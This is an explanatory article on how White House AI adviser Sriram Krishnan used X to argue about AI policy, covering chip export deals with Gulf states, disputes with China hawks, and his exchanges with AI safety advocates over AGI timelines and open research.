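# Sriram Krishnan's use of X to argue about AI policy

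## Krishnan's White House role and his X account

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence from 20 January 2025 to 30 June 2026. He posted on X (formerly Twitter) as @sriramk before, during and after that job, and had about 310,000 followers in June 2026. He used the account to promote the Trump administration's AI policies and to argue with journalists, China hawks and AI safety advocates who disliked those policies. The China hawks prioritized keeping advanced technology from China over export sales, while the AI safety advocates thought advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and needed safeguards or limits.

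David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump made his "AI and crypto czar", worked closely with Krishnan and posted on the same subjects, often more sharply. Some of the best-known lines of the period came from Sacks rather than Krishnan.

### Career and audience

Krishnan moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft and became a citizen in 2016. After Microsoft, he held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). At Twitter he helped shape the home timeline, the stream of posts users see when they open the app, according to his Milken Institute biography, *Sriram Krishnan*.

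Krishnan became more widely known through a talk show that he and his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, started on the audio app Clubhouse during the pandemic. Their guests included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and they later turned the show into a podcast. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter the following year. Axios described him as the firm's emissary to Twitter after the takeover, spending time in Musk's "war room" with Sacks and others. He then ran the firm's first European office, in London, where he invested mostly in crypto.

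Judging by that career, his followers when he joined the government were mostly technology people, including founders, engineers, product managers, investors and crypto enthusiasts. The White House job also gave policy analysts, AI researchers and reporters a reason to read him, as well as critics who quote him to disagree with him.

Anyone can read a public post on X, but replies and quote posts reach different audiences. A reply appears beneath the original post, so it mostly reaches people already following that conversation. A quote post reproduces someone else's post below a comment and goes out to the quoter's own followers, so it is the usual way to scrutinize an opponent's words. A thread is a chain of posts by one author, used for anything too long or too structured for a single post.

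### The job

Krishnan first worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to another Milken Institute biography. In 2026 he moved to the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. Krishnan later disclosed that Sacks had recruited him.

The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile that dwells on Krishnan's industry ties, gives the fullest list of what he worked on. It credits him with helping to draft the AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI policy document of July 2025; the National AI Policy Framework, which set out similar priorities for Congress; and the December 2025 executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws.

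Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks and Krishnan produced the Action Plan. But one of the people who worked on it, in an essay published on release day under the plan's own title, *America's AI Action Plan*, named its authors as Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office, Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in his capacity as national security adviser. Both accounts can be true if Krishnan did much of the drafting and more senior officials signed, and it is fair to call him an author in that looser sense.

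Krishnan joined the American delegations to the AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and in India in 2026, and went to the Gulf in May 2025 before Trump's visit. On these trips, according to the Revolving Door Project, he advocated for the "American AI stack", a package of US-made chips, models and applications for other countries to adopt. In India he told the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism".

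Late in Krishnan's time at the White House, in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company, agreed to let the government examine their models before public release. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, wrote that Krishnan helped broker the agreement. PYMNTS, relying on Bloomberg, described a smaller role in *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, reporting that he belonged to a team that helped persuade the companies. Either role fits awkwardly with his complaints about too much governance. The arrangement was voluntary, however, which matters for his later insistence that Trump would never create a licensing regulator for AI.

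### The fight over his appointment

Trump announced the appointment on 22 December 2024, and within days a post Krishnan had written in November started a fight on X about immigration. The explainer *What's the row over Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan's immigration views?* quotes the post, in which he wrote that anything "to remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration would be huge".

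A green card gives its holder permanent residence. By law, no country can receive more than 7% of the roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year, New Lines Magazine explained. That is about 9,800 per country, regardless of population. Because so many Indians apply, they wait far longer, 11 years according to the South Asian Herald.

Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, found the November post and called the appointment "deeply disturbing". She also said Krishnan's position was "not America First policy" and accused the technology executives around Trump of being there to enrich themselves, Fortune (2024) reported. Former congressman Matt Gaetz and others joined the opposition. Axios wrote that the backlash quickly turned openly racist.

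Sacks defended Krishnan, writing that he was not a "career leftist", would have "no influence over U.S. immigration policy", and had argued only against caps by country, not against every limit. Sacks also said that Krishnan had been a citizen for a decade, but it was about eight years. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, defended Krishnan too, as an example of American exceptionalism.

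Sacks's reading fits the first half of the post. Lifting the country caps would, on its own, change who gets the 140,000 green cards but not how many are issued. The second half, about unlocking skilled immigration, is vaguer, and a reader could reasonably take it as a wish for more skilled immigration. So Loomer had found a real disagreement between Krishnan and the restrictionists in Trump's coalition, though on a subject outside his new job. Other critics claimed that he wanted more H-1B visas, the temporary work visas that technology companies rely on, and the explainer that reproduced his post repeated the claim. According to Axios, he had made no specific comment on H-1Bs.

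By then the argument, which an old one-sentence post by Krishnan had set off after his appointment, was no longer only about him. Ibssa (2024) reported in *Musk, Ramaswamy spar with Trump supporters over H-1B work visas* that Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked to lead his cost-cutting effort, supported H-1B visas, which put them at odds with some of Trump's far-right supporters. Krishnan's appointment went ahead.

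### Announcing policy on X

A White House adviser with a large following might be expected to break news. On the three big policy steps of 2025, Krishnan didn't.

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips according to a country's tier, and it also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain closed models. It was due to take effect on 15 May. The Commerce Department began rescinding it on 13 May and promised a replacement, without saying what it would be or when it would come, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

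The news was out well before that date. On 9 May Bloomberg ran a short item by Klimasinska (2025), *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*, based entirely on a post by Sacks: "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go." Even that post came after the news, since the item cited an earlier Bloomberg story on Trump's plan to rescind the rule.

Around that time, Krishnan himself posted that he, Sacks and many others had been stressing the need for "broad partner ecosystems using American AI stack rather than onerous complicated regulations". He gave no date and didn't describe what would replace the rule. The post promoted a decision that others had already made public, and it summarized in one sentence the case for chip exports that China hawks would attack over the next year.

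Krishnan was even quieter about the AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025. No known post of his from that month announced or explained it. Sacks explained it in a ten-post thread on 26 July. Sacks (2025) recapped the week (a presidential speech, the plan itself and three executive orders), then went through the themes one at a time, beginning with the idea of an AI race like the space race. This was a good use of a thread, as a guide to a document already published. Krishnan gave his version in person at a Politico conference in September, where, according to the Revolving Door Project's summary, he reduced the plan to three aims: build the data centres and energy supply that AI needs, give American companies the resources to lead, and get the world using American AI rather than Chinese.

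The executive order on state AI laws came closest to being Krishnan's own achievement. It targeted state regulation that ran counter to Trump's AI policy, and Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, called him instrumental in crafting it. But Trump announced it himself, posting on Monday 8 December 2025, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week" (Bellan, 2025, *'ONE RULE'*). He signed it that Thursday, and a photograph published with Pluribus News' *Trump signs order to halt state AI regulations* (2025) shows Krishnan handing him a pen.

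After the signing, Krishnan posted that the order would protect AI companies from "onerous state laws" and help America "dominate and lead in this AI race". He was again promoting a policy, and by then anyone could read the text. Pluribus News expected a legal fight over whether the order could stop the states.

Someone who followed @sriramk in 2025 to learn what the government was about to do would have learned it sooner elsewhere, because presidents like to make their own announcements and Sacks outranked Krishnan. The account offered an official's opinion of the policy in his own words, and readers could reply to it.

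### The resignation post

On 6 June 2026, Krishnan posted on X that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. He gave no reason for leaving. "This journey has been the privilege of a lifetime," he wrote. He said that after a break he would be "helping tackle some of the large challenges facing America on AI", with "more on that later".

The time he sent this post can be worked out to the second, because every post on X has an ID number that contains a timestamp. The upper part of the number counts milliseconds from a moment in November 2010. The last 22 binary digits identify the machine that issued the number and distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304), dropping the fraction, and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, which is how most computers keep time.

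Brady's report links to a post with the ID 2063301081099034660. Dividing the ID gives 491,929,312,014, and adding the constant gives 1,780,764,286,671, which is 16:44:46 UTC on 6 June, or 12:44 p.m. in Washington. The link leads to the second version of the post, and a new version gets a new ID, so the first must have gone up somewhat earlier.

The *South China Morning Post* had a Reuters story online at 19:44 UTC, three hours after the second version. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) took its news and both Krishnan quotations from the post and added only context. A longer copy of the same story, Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), covered Trump's interest in taking government stakes in AI companies, the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, and an executive order issued that Tuesday asking developers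 to submit their most capable models for voluntary security tests. Reuters said Krishnan had given no reason for leaving. Readers may infer one from seeing his exit described alongside this friction, but nothing in the story supports that.

Bloomberg's report, as PYMNTS relayed it, cited a statement from a White House spokesman and a post by Sacks praising Krishnan's part in the push for "American AI dominance". It also said that Krishnan would stay on as an adviser. Constantin reported that Krishnan planned to found an outside institution to influence AI policy, which was much more specific than "more on that later". Both PYMNTS and Constantin still called Sacks the White House AI czar, though he had left that role earlier in the year for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published later in June, described Sacks' position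 correctly. It also named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state AI laws, as the person now carrying on their work inside the White House.

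## The dispute with China hawks over AI chip exports

Krishnan did not say who the partners would be in his May 2025 post in favour of "broad partner ecosystems". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long essays on AI news, quoted the post that month and agreed with part of it. He thought countries such as Mexico, Poland and Portugal probably deserved better access to chips than the Diffusion Rule gave them. But it bothered him that talk of broad partnerships kept leading to sales to a few Gulf states he did not trust.

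During Trump's visit to the region that May, the administration announced chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Sacks and Krishnan led the negotiating team, according to Mowshowitz's second essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The largest project was a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, calculated that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI site announced by then.

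Krishnan posted that it had been "an amazing week". He wrote that the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region" and came with "rigorous security guarantees" against diversion and unauthorized access. The China hawks doubted that the lock-in was worth much or that the guarantees would hold.

### Krishnan's case

Krishnan gave his reasons on 19 May to TBPN (2025), a live talk show about technology. He argued that the software company with the biggest ecosystem wins, as Microsoft did with Windows and Office. He said a country that buys American chips will tune its models to them and its applications to those models, and developers will build on top. The deal, he said, had got the Gulf states "hooked on American AI". One of the hosts objected that developers swap one language model for another all the time. Krishnan accepted that a country could switch in theory,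 but he expected it to find that very hard after four or five years of investment.

He wanted to keep out Huawei, the Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment and AI chips. He said the comparison with Huawei's spread in 5G networks came up "probably every single day".

He also thought the press had missed the best terms of the deal. The Gulf investors would pay for a megawatt of data centre capacity in the United States for each megawatt they built at home. American cloud companies would run most of the chips in the Emirates, and inspections and access controls would keep China from getting the chips or using their computing power.

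In a September 2025 interview, Krishnan defined the AI race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share", he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Axios called this aspirational because nobody outside China can easily count the tokens Chinese systems produce.

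By July 2026, when he spoke to the lawyer John Quinn on the podcast *Law, disrupted*, Krishnan was emphasising allies more. He said that at the Paris summit in February 2025, ambassadors had complained to him angrily that America wouldn't sell their countries something an American teenager could get. Their resentment was real, but the complaint exaggerated the restrictions. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule let a company in a middle-tier country import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence, and most of these countries could have up to 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027. Krishnan was more accurate when he told TBPN that the rule gave the "have nots" no way to join the "haves". A government could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule set out no path into the top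 tier.

Krishnan started out close to the hawks on selling chips to China itself. On 21 May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the restrictions on China a failure. Hours later Krishnan told Bloomberg Television that there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to chips once they were inside the country, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. He agreed with Huang only about chip sales to the rest of the world.

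By September the administration was permitting limited sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, and Krishnan was defending them. "We're not giving them our best," he told a Politico conference, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He pointed out that Elon Musk alone planned to have a million of the much stronger Blackwell chips running by early 2026. At the same event he called the reason for the sales "very simple", saying they would raise America's market share, according to Whitford's *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* (2025).

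That month he also directly answered a leading critic, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had argued at the Axios event that selling chips to China was self-defeating even by the market-share standard, because the chips would help improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its progress. Both effects could be real, and which is larger depends on whether China is shorter of chips or of money to develop them. Its AI companies were clearly short of chips.

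### The hawks' case

Mowshowitz thought Krishnan and Sacks were wrong to focus on market share in chips. He thought it mattered more who has the compute, and that a country that sells off its chips to protect its lead in chipmaking gives away the benefit of that lead. He owned Nvidia shares, and joked that market share concerned him only as a shareholder. He also doubted the lock-in, since a programmer can often switch an application to another AI model by editing a few lines of code.

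Schneider disputed the premise that customers refused American chips would buy from China instead. "The Gulf's BATNA wasn't Huawei chips, it was no chips," he wrote, meaning its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. He estimated that the United States was offering the Gulf ten times as many chips as Huawei could supply any time soon. Mowshowitz added that China was so short of chips that any exports would reduce its own supply, which China hawks should welcome. If they were right, Washington could have asked for much more. Schneider suggested giving American cloud companies an off-switch, or charging triple the market price and spending some of the difference on enforcement.

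Neither trusted the security terms. Mowshowitz tried to estimate the damage, starting from a Bloomberg report that American companies would get 80% of the Emirates' chips and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, the other 20%. If between 5% and 50% of G42's chips ended up in the wrong hands and none of the others did, the loss would be 1% to 10% of the total. On a finished Abu Dhabi campus, that would be 25,000 to 250,000 chips.

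The 5% to 50% range, however, was a chatbot's guess. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI's o3 how many chips G42 would lose if security consisted of counting server racks. The calculation fairly illustrates how a small share for G42 limits the harm, but it isn't evidence of how many chips anyone would divert. It also leaves out remote use, where a Chinese company rents time on a chip without moving it. Mowshowitz considered that the bigger danger.

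Even so, he could accept the deal if the security was strong, no better terms were available, America lacked the money or electricity to use the chips itself, and friendship with the Gulf states was worth more than it appeared to him as an outsider.

Most of his essay answered Sacks. Sacks had said that an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks", because the racks were eight feet tall and weighed two tons. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reported that Sacks repeated the point in June. Sacks had also posted that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement concerned about AI risk, were rebranding themselves as China hawks.

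Krishnan made a milder version of the racks joke on TBPN, saying that nobody could hide the boxes under a T-shirt. His version has the same weakness, because a thief can take the chips out of the box. But he also promised controls on remote access, which Mowshowitz had criticized Sacks for ignoring. Near the end of his essay, Mowshowitz reproduced Krishnan's "amazing week" post and replied in one sentence that he hoped the administration was right but worried that it was wrong. Krishnan is not known to have replied to him or to Schneider.

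### Market share or compute

How much market share matters depends partly on how soon AI might far surpass people. If that is decades away, chips are a valuable export like any other, and losing customers to Huawei is a serious setback. If it is a few years away, the country with the most compute in those years may gain an advantage that no later sales could offset. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended chip sales on the first assumption, arguing that AI progress had plateaued. AI progressed much too fast in 2026 for that argument to hold. Krishnan could not easily use it anyway, since he told Quinn that "we are riding this exponent" and that models would keep getting better.

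Chip sales to China have not properly tested either side's argument. In December 2025 the administration said it would permit sales of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. According to Lawfare, Sacks supplied the theory that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than a China driven to build its own. The decision weakened Krishnan's September assurance, though the H200 was still not America's best chip. As of June 2026, however, the Chinese authorities had not let their AI companies buy the chips Washington had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The approval therefore produced little of either the market share Krishnan wanted or the Chinese computing power the hawks feared.

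The evidence is better on whether Huawei could have supplied the Gulf. In 2025 China was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this too few to train frontier models, because many were defective and several developers had to share them. For 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million from American companies. He also writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. Schneider was right that Huawei had nothing comparable to offer in 2025, and it still doesn't make chips in comparable quantities.

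Chinese developers have struggled with Huawei's chips too. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had failed to train its latest model on them. Feith says Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But inference, which means running a finished model, is easier than training a new one, and Krishnan said on TBPN that Gulf governments mostly wanted inference. His warning was also about customers switching several years later, so Huawei's present weakness does not refute it. But Feith's forecast that Nvidia's chips could be 17 times more powerful than Huawei's by 2027 is evidence against it.

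### Whether the security terms could hold

Few chips reached the Gulf while the original terms applied. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). That wording could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the approval as enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Heim's figures for the Abu Dhabi campus work out at two kilowatts per chip, so 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, which suggests the limit was 35,000 each.

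By mid-July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, and Humain had received at least some. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that defended the deals, had forecast in *AI Arrives in the Middle East* that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands for 2026. With so few delivered, the lack of any known large diversion from the Gulf is little evidence of whether the safeguards work.

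The administration then removed many of those safeguards. On 14 July 2026, two weeks after Krishnan left, the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. G42 no longer needed licences for advanced chips, and the limits on Chinese remote access had been conditions of those licences. Emirati officials had reportedly promised to turn G42 into a mostly American-owned company, which would restore some oversight. But the change removed the protection Krishnan had promoted on X and on TBPN, which mattered most for remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already called the cloud "a path of least resistance" for Chinese buyers who could not import chips. Krishnan discussed allies' access with Quinn two weeks after the July change but did not mention it.

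Carnegie had warned in May 2025 that country-by-country bargaining would either stall or produce lopsided deals. Talks with the Emirates stalled for a year and then, in Just Security's judgement, produced a lopsided deal. Scrapping the Diffusion Rule without a replacement also caused a problem outside the Emirates. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the attempt to rescind the rule opened a loophole for advanced chip exports that the Commerce Department closed only on 31 May 2026.

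Smugglers do get AI chips into China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, called this "just a fact", according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on exported chips. His admission weakens the argument that the machines are too big to steal, though it does not show that chips leaked from any Gulf data centre. The group also quotes Krishnan as acknowledging "broad and bipartisan concern" about smuggling. But in his Bloomberg remark, Krishnan used almost the same words about a different concern, what might happen to chips inside China, so the quotation is weak support for the group's point.

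### American supply

The hawks also worried that exports would leave American companies short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, arguing that with supply limited, every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use. Nvidia replied, in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, that the H20s it sold to China were a different product from the chips its American customers wanted. That is a reasonable answer about the H20, but it doesn't apply to sales to the Gulf, which was buying the same Blackwell chips as everyone else.

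So far the Gulf has taken very few chips. Even 35,000 for each company would be about 1% of the American output that Feith cites for 2026. A finished Abu Dhabi campus would need 2.5 million, more than a third of that output, though the orders would be spread over several years. Krishnan has promised matching data centres in America, but these would not help if the chips for them had gone to Abu Dhabi.

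The trade makes more sense if America lacks the electricity to run all its chips. SemiAnalysis and the economist Tyler Cowen both stressed the Gulf's plentiful energy, and Cowen thought local opposition would stop America from building fast enough. Mowshowitz replied that America could choose to build the power plants. According to Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months on average in the Emirates before the Iran war, compared with roughly two years in the United States. Iranian drones and missiles have since struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. Just Security calculated that a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States if it faced a six-month delay, slightly higher building costs and war insurance.

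## The dispute with AI safety advocates over AGI and open research

Selling chips for market share makes more sense if AI is not about to surpass people. In an August 2025 post, Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI, or artificial general intelligence, "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and said he would write about it separately. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, the long-awaited successor to GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but definitions vary, and Krishnan didn't say how soon "imminent" was.

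### The post on imminent AGI

There was a decent case for his view at the time. GPT-4 had been a huge improvement on GPT-3, and people expected another leap, but GPT-5 was only somewhat better than o3, which OpenAI had released in April. In *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz (2025) collected the main arguments for a slowdown in order to dispute them. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, told the *Financial Times* that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better". OpenAI also seemed to be turning into a consumer company, which one X user thought an odd choice for people who expected AI to displace much of the workforce within five years.

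Industry insiders had made some bad forecasts too. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When the six months were nearly up, Mowshowitz put the figure at about 40%.

The X user Prinz replied to Krishnan that OpenAI had only given the name "GPT-5" to a cheap, fast model. Prinz said the company could have used the name four months earlier for o3, or four months later for an experimental model that had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

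Altman's explanation supports Prinz. He said OpenAI could have built another giant model, but it was short of chips and would have had to disappoint many people who wanted to use it. So it aimed for a very good model that was cheap to run. GPT-5 therefore showed what OpenAI could offer the public with the chips it had, which was less than the best it could build.

Mowshowitz added that people were judging GPT-5 by its fast version, when the slower Thinking and Pro versions were the best of their kind. OpenAI had also released so many models since GPT-4 that no single step looked large. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, thought the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Besides his remark about chatbots, Altman had also said that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

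Mowshowitz accepted Krishnan's claim if "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year. But governments have to plan further ahead than that, and he thought AGI within a few years was still a real possibility. He complained that GPT-5 was the only reason Krishnan had given. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, had just written in the *New York Times* that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Mowshowitz pointed out that even Marcus expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, which Mowshowitz thought was still soon enough to call for expensive preparations.

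If Krishnan meant that AI progress had stalled, he was wrong. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the period that includes the supposed stall. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is how people who expect AGI soon think AGI will come about.

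Whether AGI was imminent is harder to settle. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. By this measure, AI still couldn't do most of a researcher's work alone 14 months after Krishnan's post, so he was right if he meant that AGI was more than a year away. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is a poor reason to stop planning for AGI, and one disappointing product couldn't have proved that AGI was more than a few years away.

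Krishnan's own view seems to have shifted. By July 2026 he was telling Quinn that AI was on an exponential path.

### The attack on Jack Clark

Krishnan gave more of his reasons in October 2025, after Sacks attacked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In a published speech, Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. Clark wanted people in the industry to tell the public what worried them, listen to the response and use it to work out policy.

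Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit a company and hurt its rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy".

Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and added a long one of his own. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan argued effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. He complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and said its members were using their influence in California to "sneak in" rules that would bind every other state.

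The accusation about California is partly true. Most of the leading American AI companies are based there, so a California law reaches much of the industry, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a state law requiring more transparency from large developers. But this was done openly. Clark said publicly that he would prefer a federal standard and hoped SB 53 would provide evidence for one. According to *AI #138 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, 2025), Sacks himself had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for national law.

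The rest of Krishnan's post was more conciliatory. He wrote that safety organizations employed smart people, including friends of his, who did good technical work. But he thought they hired too many people who agreed with each other, and that this tainted the work. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), below 10%. He asked why organizations like Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, paid for most AI forecasting. He also asked how often safety researchers talked to people who use or sell AI, or to critics such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* summarized this as a charge that safety advocates were out of touch.

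Mowshowitz disliked much of the post but called it a far better way to disagree than Sacks's. He answered that Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts because hardly anyone else would. It had also given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI's research abilities, and Kapoor had hosted a panel at the conference where Clark spoke. Mowshowitz conceded some ground on whether outsiders would forecast differently, because superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had given researchers lower risks and later dates than he did. He thought their answers were nonsense but admitted that he would have trumpeted a high estimate from them, so he had to treat the low one as some evidence.

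He also thought 10% was an exceptionally low bar for p(doom), and a survey supports him. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 poll of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. So a p(doom) above 10% doesn't indicate ideological hiring. But a safety organization with nobody below 10% would be unrepresentative of the field, and Krishnan was entitled to ask about it.

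Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, conceded more, agreeing that parts of the movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, that forecasters hadn't always consulted a wide enough range of experts, and that the movement had lobbied effectively, above all under Biden. But he said its members were afraid of what AI would do, not upset about losing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also complained that some of the people warning about AI were sensational and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He still thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

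Krishnan ended with a thought experiment in which someone in 1997 studied whether Google's search algorithm would help people make biological weapons, and decided that search was a threat to mankind. He wrote that this kind of caution could have stopped a lot of technology and handed it to America's adversaries. Mowshowitz replied that practically nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, whereas many people had worried about AI long before it worked. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the worries are correct. Krishnan also wrote in his post that there were "multiple timelines possible with huge error bars", which was a more defensible position than the one he had taken in August.

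### Open research and the singularity

On 10 June 2026, four days after announcing his departure from the White House, Krishnan wrote on X that belief in open research and belief in an accelerating singularity were on a collision course, and he sided with openness.

Open research means publishing methods, code and sometimes a model's weights, so that anyone can check and build on the work. This exposes mistakes, lets universities and small companies take part, and makes it harder for a few firms to control the technology. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Anyone who thinks it is approaching has a reason for secrecy, because publishing a method for improving AI helps all developers move faster, including careless and hostile ones.

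Krishnan was right that the two beliefs conflict. When METR studied Anthropic four months later, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of an important finding.

Even without a singularity, there is a case for restricting access to dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a few malicious users could cause a disaster. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse and cut people off. If it publishes them, users can remove the safeguards, and, as Mowshowitz wrote in reply to Krishnan, nobody can take the weights back. Ó hÉigeartaigh had some sympathy for open models. He thought AI might at some point become too powerful to release openly, but he couldn't tell where that point was.

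Because the danger point is so uncertain, the burden of proof matters a lot. If openness is the default, anyone who wants to restrict a model has to show that it is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, puts the burden on developers instead. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and strong public support for it.

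Ball couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule, and he feared the kind of global authority needed to enforce it. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Krishnan endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to Ball that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour ban was far easier to put into practice.

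Ball's worry about enforcement is serious, but Krishnan's label was wrong, since the statement does not apply to ordinary AI. Mowshowitz noted that the label was also hard to reconcile with Krishnan's August post. If superintelligence was far off, a ban on it would hardly affect AI companies for years.

Krishnan's default works well for most research papers. Few are dangerous, and making scientists prove each one harmless would delay a lot of useful work. The default works less well for the weights of the most powerful models, because releasing them is irreversible. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, so it is reasonable to expect them to test for dangerous capabilities before release and show the results. The voluntary government testing that Krishnan had helped arrange a month earlier was a step in that direction.

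The June thread also gives the best evidence of how quickly Krishnan replies to people. Judging by the post IDs, he answered Garry Tan, an ally who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, after about 24 minutes. He answered Yann LeCun, another ally and a leading AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, after about 2 hours and 14 minutes. Two replies in one thread can't establish a habit, and we know of no reply to an opponent to compare them with. Krishnan does know his opponents' ideas, however. He has posted about White House discussions in which he talked about ideas from LessWrong, a web forum where many of the arguments about AI risk developed.

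### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

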